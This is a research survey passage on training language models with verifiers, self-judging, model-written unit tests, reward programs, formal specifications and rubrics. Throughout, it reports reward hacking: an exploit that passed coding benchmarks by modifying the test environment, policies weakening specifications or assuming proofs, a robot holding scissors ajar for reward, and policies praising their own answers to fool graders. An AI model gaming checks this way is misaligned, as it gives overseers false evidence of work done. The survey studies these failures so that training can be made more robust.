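### Can learning to judge replace learning to solve?

In DeepSeekMath-V2, skill at judging helps train a prover. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct connection between judging and solving by training a model only to judge its own answers and then measuring how well it solved problems.

The policy answered each problem eight times, and a program checked the answers against the reference. Chen and colleagues dropped malformed answers and problems that the policy never solved, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They used GRPO to train the model to classify each answer as correct or incorrect, rewarding correct classifications. A comparison run used the standard reward for correct solutions. Both runs lasted 1,000 steps.

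| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The solving columns give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the judging columns give accuracy on another model's solutions. Training to judge produced about the same solving ability as training to solve, and the 7-billion-parameter model used only about a quarter as many tokens per answer. Alternating between the two objectives gave averages of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3, the best results for the smallest and largest models.

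Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does little to improve judging. Results from the two smaller models support this, but in the largest model, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to judge did (5.0 points). The two methods may have led to similar solving scores partly because both produced small gains. With majority voting over 32 answers, the smallest model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

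In this experiment, "self-verify" means that the model judges its own answers, but every verdict label came from a reference answer. The method still needs labels, although it changes what the model learns from them.

### Rules and models on answers that are hard to compare

Marking an answer can require judgment, even with a reference answer. Two correct equations may look different, and a program that compares them symbolically can fail when the notation differs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared one such program, math-verify, with two language models that also see the reference: general-verifier, a small model fine-tuned for matching answers, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

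They used each of the three to train Qwen3-4B-Base on two collections of problems: DeepScaleR, which has mostly numerical answers, and the Principia Collection, which asks for equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. Before this training, the model averaged 13.31 across the evaluation benchmarks.

| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Policy trained on DeepScaleR | Policy trained on Principia |
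|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier mattered little for numerical answers but a great deal for complex ones. On Principia, training with general-verifier left the policy worse than before, even though general-verifier agreed with human judgments far more often than math-verify did.

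The 168 test cases include only answers on which math-verify and another model, o3, disagreed. Each verdict is either "equivalent" or "not equivalent", so exactly one of the two is right in every case, and their scores (5.95% for math-verify and 94.05% for o3) must add up to 100%. Math-verify's score therefore doesn't show how often it is right on ordinary answers, where the two may usually agree.

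Agreement also doesn't show whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. In this test, 17% of the answers that general-verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A policy can learn to produce wrong answers that a verifier accepts, which may explain the decline. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude more broadly that even slight imperfections in a verifier can do serious damage. But in another of their experiments, with a different policy and different problems, general-verifier raised average accuracy from 35.20% to 37.67%, while math-verify raised it only to 35.67%.

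The comparison may also favour GPT-OSS-120B, because that model produced the reference answers for Principia. It answered each problem eight times and judged which answers were equivalent. An answer became the reference if at least five of the eight agreed. The large gain on Principia therefore came from a much stronger model's majority-vote answers, without human answers to the training problems.

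### A better judge on paper, a worse policy

The same paper also tested judges that see no reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled answers from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and had GPT-OSS-120B mark them right or wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, learned to reproduce these marks from 18,774 examples, writing its reasoning before each verdict. It then rewarded the policy on 3,000 problems without references. Average accuracy on five competition sets depended on whose answers the judge had trained on:

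| Qwen3-32B judge | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Not trained to judge | 41.88% |
| Trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.08% |
| Trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.41% |
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 43.41% |

The policy started at 35.20%. All three trained judges had become more accurate on new answers from the model whose answers they had trained on, but only the judge trained on the policy's answers led to a higher policy score than the untrained judge did. That score was also higher than the 41.29% the policy reached with GPT-OSS-120B, the source of the judge's labels, as the judge. The competition sets are small, so gaps of one or two points are tentative.

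A similar judge that saw reference answers was about 10 points more accurate, but the policy trained with it reached only 43.24%, so the labels brought no visible benefit to the policy. The judge's ability mattered more than the labels. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers, the policy reached 38.84%. First training it to judge them hardly improved its verdicts and lowered the policy's result to 37.79%.

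*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu et al., 2026) is a less convincing example of the mismatch. It trains a model to find places in aerial images that suit a request, such as a landing site for an emergency evacuation. The model draws a box, and a verifier sees only the cropped area and a little of its surroundings. The reward is the verifier's probability of "Yes", minus a penalty for large boxes.

Yao and colleagues trained the same model with five different verifiers. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest verification score, 67.30, and the policy trained with it found 64.90% of the test regions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 66.19, but its policy found 65.05%. The 0.15-point difference between the policies is negligible, and ranking the five verifiers by verification score gives a fairly similar order to ranking them by policy performance, with a rank correlation of 0.7.

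The verification score is also a poor measure of accuracy because it averages the probability of "Yes" over correct regions only, so a verifier that accepted every box would score 100. False acceptances mattered in training, since removing the penalty for large boxes lowered the final policy's accuracy from 71.29% to 65.88%. The final policy came from six rounds of training in which each round's model judged the next. With the penalty, it found more regions than a system trained on labelled boxes, which reached 68.11%, but its boxes fitted them less precisely.

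### When the verdicts are only part of the problem

In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a judge that worked on one task may fail on another. A vision-language model answered each question four times, a Gemini model scored the answers without a reference answer, and the vision-language model was then trained with DPO on the best and worst answers. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the training questions and by 8.0 on new ones. On MMMU, a broader set of university-level questions, average accuracy across six combinations of trained model and judge rose by 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by 1.42 on new ones.

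Faulty verdicts were not the main cause of the weak result on held-out questions. When Lin ordered the pairs by the true answers, the gain was 6.67 points on the MMMU training questions but only 0.80 on held-out ones. Evidently, little of what the model learned from the training questions carried over, even with correct labels. The held-out set had only 200 questions, so the average loss of 1.42 points is small compared with the sampling error.

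To separate the two effects, Lin compares the directions of three parameter updates. Let $F$ be the cosine between the update from the judge's preferences and the one from correct preferences on the same questions. Let $T$ be the cosine between that correct update and the correct update for new questions. The cosine between the judge's update and the correct update for new questions is then at least

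$$FT - \sqrt{1-F^2}\,\sqrt{1-T^2}$$

On MathVista, $F=0.76$ and $T=0.78$, which guarantees a cosine of at least 0.19, and the measured cosine was 0.61. For one combination on MMMU, $F=0.38$ and $T=0.31$, which lowers the bound to −0.76, too low to rule out a negative cosine. The measured cosine was −0.13, so the judge had turned a weakly useful update into a slightly harmful one.

Lin's remedy is to keep only pairs in which the judge scored the preferred answer at least 0.9. In the same MMMU case, this raised the measured cosine to +0.22. Over all six combinations, it turned the average loss on new questions into a gain of 0.98 points. Keeping pairs with a large difference between the two scores worked less well, because one answer can score very low when the other is also wrong. On one combination, stricter selection by difference lowered the share of preferred answers that were correct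 from 52% to 47%, while stricter selection by the preferred answer's score raised it to 87%.

### Reusing a labelled verifier where there are no labels

The table separates the labels that train a verifier from those used while a policy trains on its rewards.

| System | Labels used to train the verifier | Labels used while training the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Verifiers* | Reference answers | No policy training | 73% → 93.4% when choosing among answers |
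| CriticGPT | Inserted bugs and human comparisons | No policy training | Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Preference labels | No policy training | 69.9 → 72.8 on reward-model tests |
| Singh and colleagues | Equivalence to reference translations | No policy training | AUROC of 0.961 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores, later automatic labels | None for individual proofs | 118/120 on Putnam 2024 |
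| Chen and colleagues | Reference answers | The same labels, since the judge is the policy | 38.4% at 7 billion parameters, against 38.9% when trained to solve |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, judge without references | Verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B | None | 35.20% → 43.41% |
| Yao and colleagues | None for the first judge, a general model | None | 48.10% → 71.29% |
| Lin, MMMU | None added to a general model | None | −1.42 points on new questions |

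The evidence is strongest for reusing a trained verifier on new problems similar to those in its training data. DeepSeekMath-V2 trained a verifier on expert scores for one set of proofs, then used it to reward and later label many others. Aggarwal and colleagues also used their judge to reward a policy on problems like those the judge had been trained on. In both cases, the judge was trained on answers from the policy itself or a closely related model, with labels from people or a stronger model.

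Some evidence also suggests that trained verifiers can transfer to harder problems. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained a verifier on grade-school mathematics and used it to choose answers to competition problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%. But choosing among finished answers is an easier test of a verifier than training, where the policy can adapt to the verifier's mistakes.

The evidence is weakest when a verifier is used on a different kind of task. Lin's MMMU runs show that success elsewhere and rising accuracy on the training questions can both be misleading. To find out whether the policy has improved, a developer would need labelled questions from the new task that were kept out of training. Those labels would also need to cover answers from late in training, when the policy may have learned to exploit the verifier.

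## Can a model write the check as a program?

A judge without a reference answer often relies on how an answer looks, and a trained judge may need new labels when the task changes. Fluent wording doesn't affect a program's verdict, and a program normally gives the same answer the same verdict every time. If a model could write such a program from the task description alone, the program could mark any number of answers without labels.

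The definition of success still comes from the model that writes the check. Suppose the model tests a sorting function by checking only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. The computer will apply this test perfectly, but a function that always returns an empty list will pass.

Running the program is reliable only if the policy can't interfere with it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the submitted code could modify, and accepted the output as valid.

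### Reward functions for simulated robots

Engineers also train simulated robots with reinforcement learning, and the reward is usually a formula over positions, speeds and forces. Rewarding only final success rarely works. A robot arm that moves at random almost never opens a cabinet, so engineers add terms for partial credit, for instance for bringing the hand close to the handle. Finding terms that work takes a lot of trial and error.

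Eureka, a 2023 system, used GPT-4 to write reward functions as programs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how it works. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions in Python, and reinforcement learning trains a robot controller with each one. GPT-4 then receives a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training and revises the best candidate. On most tasks, the resulting rewards worked better than those written by human experts.

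To choose the best candidate, the search needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward. If $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the controller trained with reward $r$, and $F$ measures how well a controller does the task, the search looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} F(\mathcal{L}(r))$$

In Eureka, a person supplies $F$, the measure of success, which for a running robot might be its average forward speed. The language model works out how to guide the robot.

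Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt to derive $F$ as well. A language model reads a text description of the robot and a one-line objective, proposes a measure of performance, and writes code that computes it and ranks the candidate reward functions. It does this three times, and a vote across the three programs' rankings determines the best reward function. The model then writes variations on the winner, for five rounds of eight candidates.

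The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small OpenAI model gpt-4.1-nano. They compared the final rewards using success measures they had written themselves. On all five tasks, both systems' average over ten runs was worse than the simulator's default reward. The best runs looked much better. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the default at balancing a pole, making a simulated ant run, and opening a cabinet, a task on which Eureka failed almost completely. Neither system reliably beat the default at making a humanoid run.

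Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten runs with their own measures. A user without such a measure would have ten reward functions and no tested way to pick the good one. Results varied a lot from run to run, at least with such a small model. The lack of an outside measure doesn't explain the poor average, since Eureka had one and its average was also below the default. The experiment is weak evidence about vaguer goals, because an objective like "make the ant run forward as fast as possible" is already close to a measure.

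Both systems learn from trained controllers, which a model writing rewards zero-shot can't do. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this zero-shot approach as a baseline on six simulated robot-hand tasks. A DeepSeek model read the simulator's code and the task description, then wrote 16 reward functions in a single pass. Success rates were near zero on difficult tasks, such as lifting a pot with both hands.

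They attribute such failures to reward terms that sound relevant but don't lead to success. In one task, a language model wrote a reward for opening a pair of scissors, and the robot collected it by holding them slightly open without ever finishing the task. For the pot, a term based on its momentary speed made the reward too noisy to learn from.

Their remedy is a graph showing which reward terms influence success. With this graph in its prompt, the same language model reached a success rate of 0.87 on the pot and 0.92 on a catching task, still in a single pass, matching a system that used several rounds of feedback. Yang and colleagues built the graph by training controllers on 14 other tasks and recording how often each succeeded, so it depends on outside success measures for those tasks. They call the method zero-shot because the new task provides no feedback.

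### Tests that train alongside the code

The usual check on code is a unit test, which runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Writing a useful test can be much easier than solving the whole problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to write both programs and tests, with a method called CURE. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and every program runs on every test.

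They measure the value of such tests with three probabilities. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. A right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

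A correct program passes a random test with probability $p_u$, and an incorrect one with probability $p_u p_{01} + (1-p_u)p_{00}$. The difference between these probabilities, $\mu$, is the factor $J$ for a single test. Wang and colleagues prove that if $\mu$ is above zero, a correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than an incorrect one, given enough tests.

The proof assumes that the tests are independent. But when one model writes both the programs and the tests, it may misread the problem the same way each time, and more tests will then repeat the mistake. *CoSPlay* (2026), a method that repairs programs and tests together without training a model, gives this as one reason self-written tests are unreliable.

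CURE uses labels to guard against shared mistakes. A program counts as right only if it passes all the official tests for its problem. If every right program passes a generated test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If at least one right program fails the test, it loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. Suppose six programs are right and ten are wrong. If all six right programs and three of the wrong ones pass a test, it earns 7 points. A test earns 0 if every program passes it or every program fails it.

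A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that all the right programs pass, but this encourages trivial tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones with the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's. If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, $\mu$ would be 0.36 with the simpler reward and 0.42 with CURE's.

Wang and colleagues used CURE to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems. On average, the accuracy of the tests they wrote rose by 37.8 percentage points, and the accuracy of their programs rose by 5.3 points. CURE requires the official tests but no reference programs.

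A test writer trained this way can supply rewards without further labels. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter test writer to reward Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the gains were comparable to those from official tests. However, the test writer was much better at programming than the larger model, solving 74.6% of LiveBench problems on the first attempt compared with 36.4%. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can write adequate tests for itself.

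Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse" and rewards each test by how much its pattern of passes and failures reveals about which programs are correct. If every program passes, the pattern reveals nothing and the reward is zero. A test that only wrong programs pass would be just as informative as one that only correct programs pass, so the reward also requires passing to go together with correctness. The correctness scores again come from labels. The method raised first-attempt accuracy by 5.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 7.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

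*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no official tests. Its model also writes programs and tests and runs every program against every test, but a fixed rule then chooses the programs that are probably right. One rule groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and picks the group with the strongest support. The chosen programs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. This is close to majority voting, but on the programs' behaviour instead of final answers, so a program can still earn the reward if most programs and tests share its mistake.

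To discourage trivial tests, Fan and colleagues make small changes to one of the chosen programs, producing faulty copies called mutants. A test $t$ that runs properly earns

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{the chosen program passes } t] + \lambda \cdot (\text{share of mutants that fail } t)$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training. A test that the chosen program passes and 60% of the mutants fail earns 1.6 at the start and 1.9 at the end. A test that every program passes earns only 1. Taken literally, though, the formula also rewards a test that every program fails. All the mutants fail it too, so it earns $\lambda$, which is never less than the trivial test earns.

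Without labels, this training improved the programming score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by up to 14.5% relative to where it started. Fan and colleagues found that the fixed rule became less reliable as the model changed, because the rule's assumptions about how often programs and tests are right no longer held. Using as few as ten labelled problems to readjust those assumptions during training raised the improvement to 21.6%, which they describe as close to what official tests achieve.

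### Verifiers that reject good solutions

A unit test covers one input, but many tasks need a complete verifier that can judge any attempt. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current models write one. An agent, which is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as running code, receives the task's instructions and environment and writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL. The agent sees neither a reference solution nor the cases that will test its verifier, so this is zero-shot authoring.

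The benchmark has 222 tasks. In 95 of them the verifier checks calls to software tools, in 80 it checks an interaction or the resulting state of a system such as a bank's database, and in 47 it checks changes to a code repository. Yin and colleagues wrote 4,993 hidden cases to test the verifiers:

| Type of case | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | PASS | 222 |
| Valid variant, with a different form or method | PASS | 1,344 |
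| Ordinary error | FAIL | 2,629 |
| Attack on the verifier | FAIL | 798 |

They also audited the tasks' official verifiers and dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because of defects. In 35 of these, the verifier counted skipped tests as passed.

A verifier's score is the percentage of valid solutions it accepts plus the percentage of invalid ones it rejects, minus 100. This equals 100 times $J$, except that a missing verdict counts as an error. Yin and colleagues average both rates over all tasks. The table shows 7 of the 19 models, all running in the same harness (the software that manages a model's tools and steps).

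| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 3.6% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% | 14.2 |
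| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

The 19 models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Every model was more likely to reject a valid solution than to accept an invalid one. The reference-free judges in Zhou's experiments mostly made the opposite mistake and approved wrong answers.

The share of valid solutions that the verifiers accepted varied widely by task type, averaging 79.2% for tool calls, 40.2% for code and 27.7% for system states. Resistance to attacks can be misleading, because a verifier that rejects attacks may also reject most valid solutions. On the state tasks, the verifiers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted no attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions.

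### What rejecting everything would do to training

In the records of nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task, right or wrong. In a separate set of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote 68 to 75 such verifiers for the 222 tasks, depending on the settings. The figures for those runs imply that its other verifiers accepted about 97% of valid solutions. A low average acceptance rate for valid solutions can therefore come from a mixture of good verifiers and useless ones.

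Yin and colleagues didn't train a policy on these verdicts, so the effect on training described here is an inference from the GRPO formula. If a verifier rejects all the answers in a group, the rewards are equal and the task produces no update. The computation spent on those answers is wasted, but the policy doesn't learn anything wrong from them. When GPT-6 Astra writes the verifiers, this could affect about a third of the tasks.

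The inference depends on two conditions. First, the verdict must be the only reward. If training also gives a small bonus for short answers, length becomes the only source of differences in reward within the group, and GRPO scales those differences up to the size that differences in the verdict would have. Second, the verifier must reject everything the policy writes, not only the hidden cases. If the policy finds an unusual answer that the verifier accepts, training will reinforce whatever made that answer unusual.

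In one banking task, a customer applies for a credit card, and the solver may look up the customer's dispute history. The verifier's list of permitted operations omitted this lookup. All nine valid solutions in the hidden cases included it, so the verifier rejected them all. A policy trained with this verifier might learn to avoid the lookup, even though it is permitted.

### Why self-testing missed the mistakes

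The models could test their verifiers before submitting them, but this didn't help. To find out why, Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers, nearly all of which rejected every valid solution. They chose these verifiers to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

For eight of them, the author's tests contained the same mistaken assumption as the verifier. One verifier for the plotting library Matplotlib rejected changes to a folder that the task allowed solvers to edit. The author had tested it only with changes to other folders, so the tests passed. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the mistake, and neither would tests with wrong solutions, which the verifier is supposed to reject.

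For the other eight, no test with an intended correct solution passed, but the verifiers were submitted anyway. In one shopping task, the verifier had to recognise three office items, but its keyword list omitted headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score by 0.5 points in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 in another. On tool-call tasks in the first harness, the higher setting led to 63 more correct acceptances but 128 more wrong ones. The model also used up its limited trial runs much more often at the higher setting, on 77 of 127 tasks in the first harness, up from 4.

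Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a verifier back to a requirement in the task, then testing it with a solution that varies something the task leaves open. They haven't tested how well this works.

### Better instructions for the author

Zhang, Bai and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by changing the harness. Their system, Veritas, gives the author the task statement and the initial environment, but no reference solution, official tests, labels or attempts by a solver. In one benchmark, the task statement also explains what the task is meant to test. (Veritas and VerifierBench share three authors, so their findings aren't fully independent.)

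Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- An evidence header lists what the verifier will be able to see, such as the messages and the database before and after. If the messages and the database disagree, the database decides, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so.
- A library of 19,603 rules covers requirements that tasks often leave unstated in finance, law, airlines and banking. The author looks up the rules that apply.
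- Nine principles explain how to write a fair check. For example, a solution that merely claims success must fail, and a correct one must pass even if it looks different from the expected solution.

Veritas also tests each verifier on an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched initial environment, and has the author rewrite any verifier that accepts it. Getting a known wrong attempt takes no extra work, unlike getting a known correct one, so this test can catch a verifier that is too lenient but not one that is too strict.

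To evaluate the verifiers, Zhang, Bai and colleagues compare their verdicts with official ones using Cohen's $\kappa$. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and a verifier that rejects everything gets 0. They count missing verdicts as wrong. The same model, GLM-5.2, wrote all the verifiers in this table:

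| Harness | τ²-bench (customer service) | SWE-bench Verified (code) | Terminal-Bench (command line) | TB-Science (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 0.688 | 0.599 | 0.387 | 0.351 |
| OpenCode | 0.563 | 0.678 | 0.336 | 0.474 |
| pi | 0.238 | 0.693 | 0.048 | −0.201 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.185 | 0.518 | −0.043 | 0.165 |
| Hermes | 0.287 | 0.503 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Claude Code | 0.726 | 0.557 | 0.238 | 0.144 |
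| Gemini CLI | 0.164 | 0.396 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| Veritas | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.548 |

Veritas, which is OpenCode with the three additions, scored highest on all four benchmarks, but it led the next best harness by only 0.03 to 0.08, and most results come from a single run. The ordinary harnesses differed much more from one another, in some cases because the agent never delivered a verifier. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers written in pi agreed best with the official verdicts when they returned a verdict, but 67 of 189 attempts received no verdict.

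The advantage didn't hold for every model. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the author, Codex CLI did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could be compared.

Extra information helped only with the principles. On τ²-bench, removing the principles lowered Veritas's score from 0.787 to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode. Without them, the author wrote more checks, which rejected more correct solutions. Even the full system was too strict on Terminal-Bench, where its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

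Labels also helped to shape Veritas. Its developers tried 32 rounds of edits and kept an edit only if it improved agreement with official verdicts on a set of validation tasks. The τ²-bench and SWE-bench scores come from tasks used in this process. The other two benchmarks were not used, so they are a fairer test. Zhang, Bai and colleagues leave testing the verifiers inside a training loop to future work. Most of the attempts in their evaluation were artificial, such as a reference solution with one file corrupted, whereas a policy in training could learn to produce attempts that exploit a verifier's gaps.

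### A proof of the wrong statement

Formal verification goes further than testing because it covers every possible input. A programmer writes a specification, which states in logic what the program must guarantee, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. A program can pass this check and still be wrong if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate a specification with a function that searches an array for a value $x$ and returns a position $i$. The specification has three conditions:

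1. $i$ lies between 0 and the length of the array.
2. If $i$ is less than the length, the entry at position $i$ equals $x$.
3. No entry before position $i$ equals $x$.

Suppose a model wrote this specification but left out the third condition. A useless function that always returns the length of the array, meaning "not found", could then be proved to satisfy the specification for every input.

Rewarding a policy for successful proofs gives it an incentive to weaken the specification in this way. Ma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models wrote such weakened specifications, so they supply the specification themselves and don't let the policy change it. The policy writes the program and the hints that the verifier needs for the proof. An audit then checks that the specification is unchanged and that the policy hasn't made the verifier assume something that was supposed to be proved.

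The audit takes priority over the verifier's verdict. A submission's score is

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{specification changed}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof assumed}] + 2\cdot[\text{proof complete and honest}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. $\Omega$ is a weighted share of the required proof steps that succeed. Ma and colleagues fix the list of required steps in advance, so the policy can't raise $\Omega$ by setting itself easier ones. The bonus of 2 also requires an unchanged specification. The possible scores are:

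| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs and specifications in the Dafny language. After training, it wrote fully verified programs for 93.5% of new problems, up from 66.1%. With a reward that gave credit only for complete proofs, it reached only 71.0%, because that reward can't distinguish between failed attempts. For each method, they report the checkpoint that did best on these same problems, so all the results after training are somewhat optimistic.

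This result is a success for model-written proofs but not for model-written specifications, because each problem came with a trusted statement of what the program should do, which serves as a label.

Another experiment shows that even a trusted specification may not cover the whole task. The policy had to fix a reported problem in a real Python project and write a small verified program that captured the required behaviour. After training, with a second model helping with the proofs, 88.1% of the verified programs for new problems met their specifications. Only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests, up from 59.6% before training. The proof applies only to the small program and does not guarantee that the change to the real project behaves the same way.

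## Can a model write the grading rubric?

A program can test code, but it can't tell whether a message to a landlord is friendly or whether medical advice suits the patient. For such requests a model can write a rubric, and another model, the grader, marks each of its criteria as met or not met. Where the self-rewarding judges described earlier gave one overall score, a rubric splits the judgment into smaller questions and adds up the results. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, write the reward for an answer $y$ as

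$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $c_k$, and $v$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and costs points. The denominator adds up only the positive weights, so the highest possible reward is 1.

Suppose a tenant asks for a short, friendly message about broken heating, and a model writes the four criteria below. One answer has two sentences and the other has ten.

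| Criterion | Weight | Two sentences | Ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the heating has stopped working | 5 | met | met |
| Asks for a repair by a particular date | 3 | met | met |
| Mentions the landlord's legal duty to provide heating | 1 | not met | met |
| Offers times when someone can visit | 1 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The tenant would probably prefer the short message. The long one earns an extra point for a legal reminder that makes it less friendly, and its six remaining sentences don't lower its score. If most answers in a GRPO group resemble the short one, GRPO's scaling turns this small difference in reward into a strong push towards the long one. A fifth criterion that deducts 3 points for more than five sentences would lower the long answer's reward to 0.7, but the rubric's author has to think of including it.

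### Wrong criteria and wrong marks

In this example the grader marked every criterion correctly, but the rubric was faulty. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples. In the first, the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so it doesn't penalize an answer that also places Paris in Asia. In the second, the rubric asks for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain, so a wrong one passes.

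The grader can also misapply a good criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which policies learned to praise their own responses, for instance by stating that the advice they were about to give was the most relevant. Graders often scored these responses as if the praise were true.

A better grader fixes only the second kind of error. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that separates the two. Even with strong graders, training on rubrics produced answers that scored well on the rubric, but judges without a rubric rated them worse overall. The answers were more complete but contained more factual errors and more unnecessary material.

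Rezaei and colleagues derive a limit on the damage from missing criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, that the rubric contains some of these with the right weights, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The difference between the true training update and the one based on the rubric is then at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\;\sum_{k \text{ missing}} |w_k|$$

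The limit grows with the total weight of the missing criteria, so leaving out one important criterion can do more harm than leaving out several minor ones. The limit doesn't cover criteria that don't belong in the rubric, such as the legal reminder.

### From human principles to a rubric for every prompt

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people wrote general principles and a model used them to judge model-written answers. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) count it among the early efforts to turn unstated ideas of quality into explicit criteria.

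*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rubric for each prompt, written with guidance from experts. It tried two ways to turn the rubric into a reward. One adds up the weighted marks, as in the formula above, and the other shows the grader the whole rubric and asks for a single score.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model compares its own answers in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics describe a good assistant's general values, some target known ways of gaming the reward, and others were written by human annotators for particular kinds of instruction. The model also keeps training as a critic on tasks with checkable answers, which is meant to keep its judgment of open-ended answers sound. Labels therefore enter the training through both the human-written rubrics and the checkable tasks.

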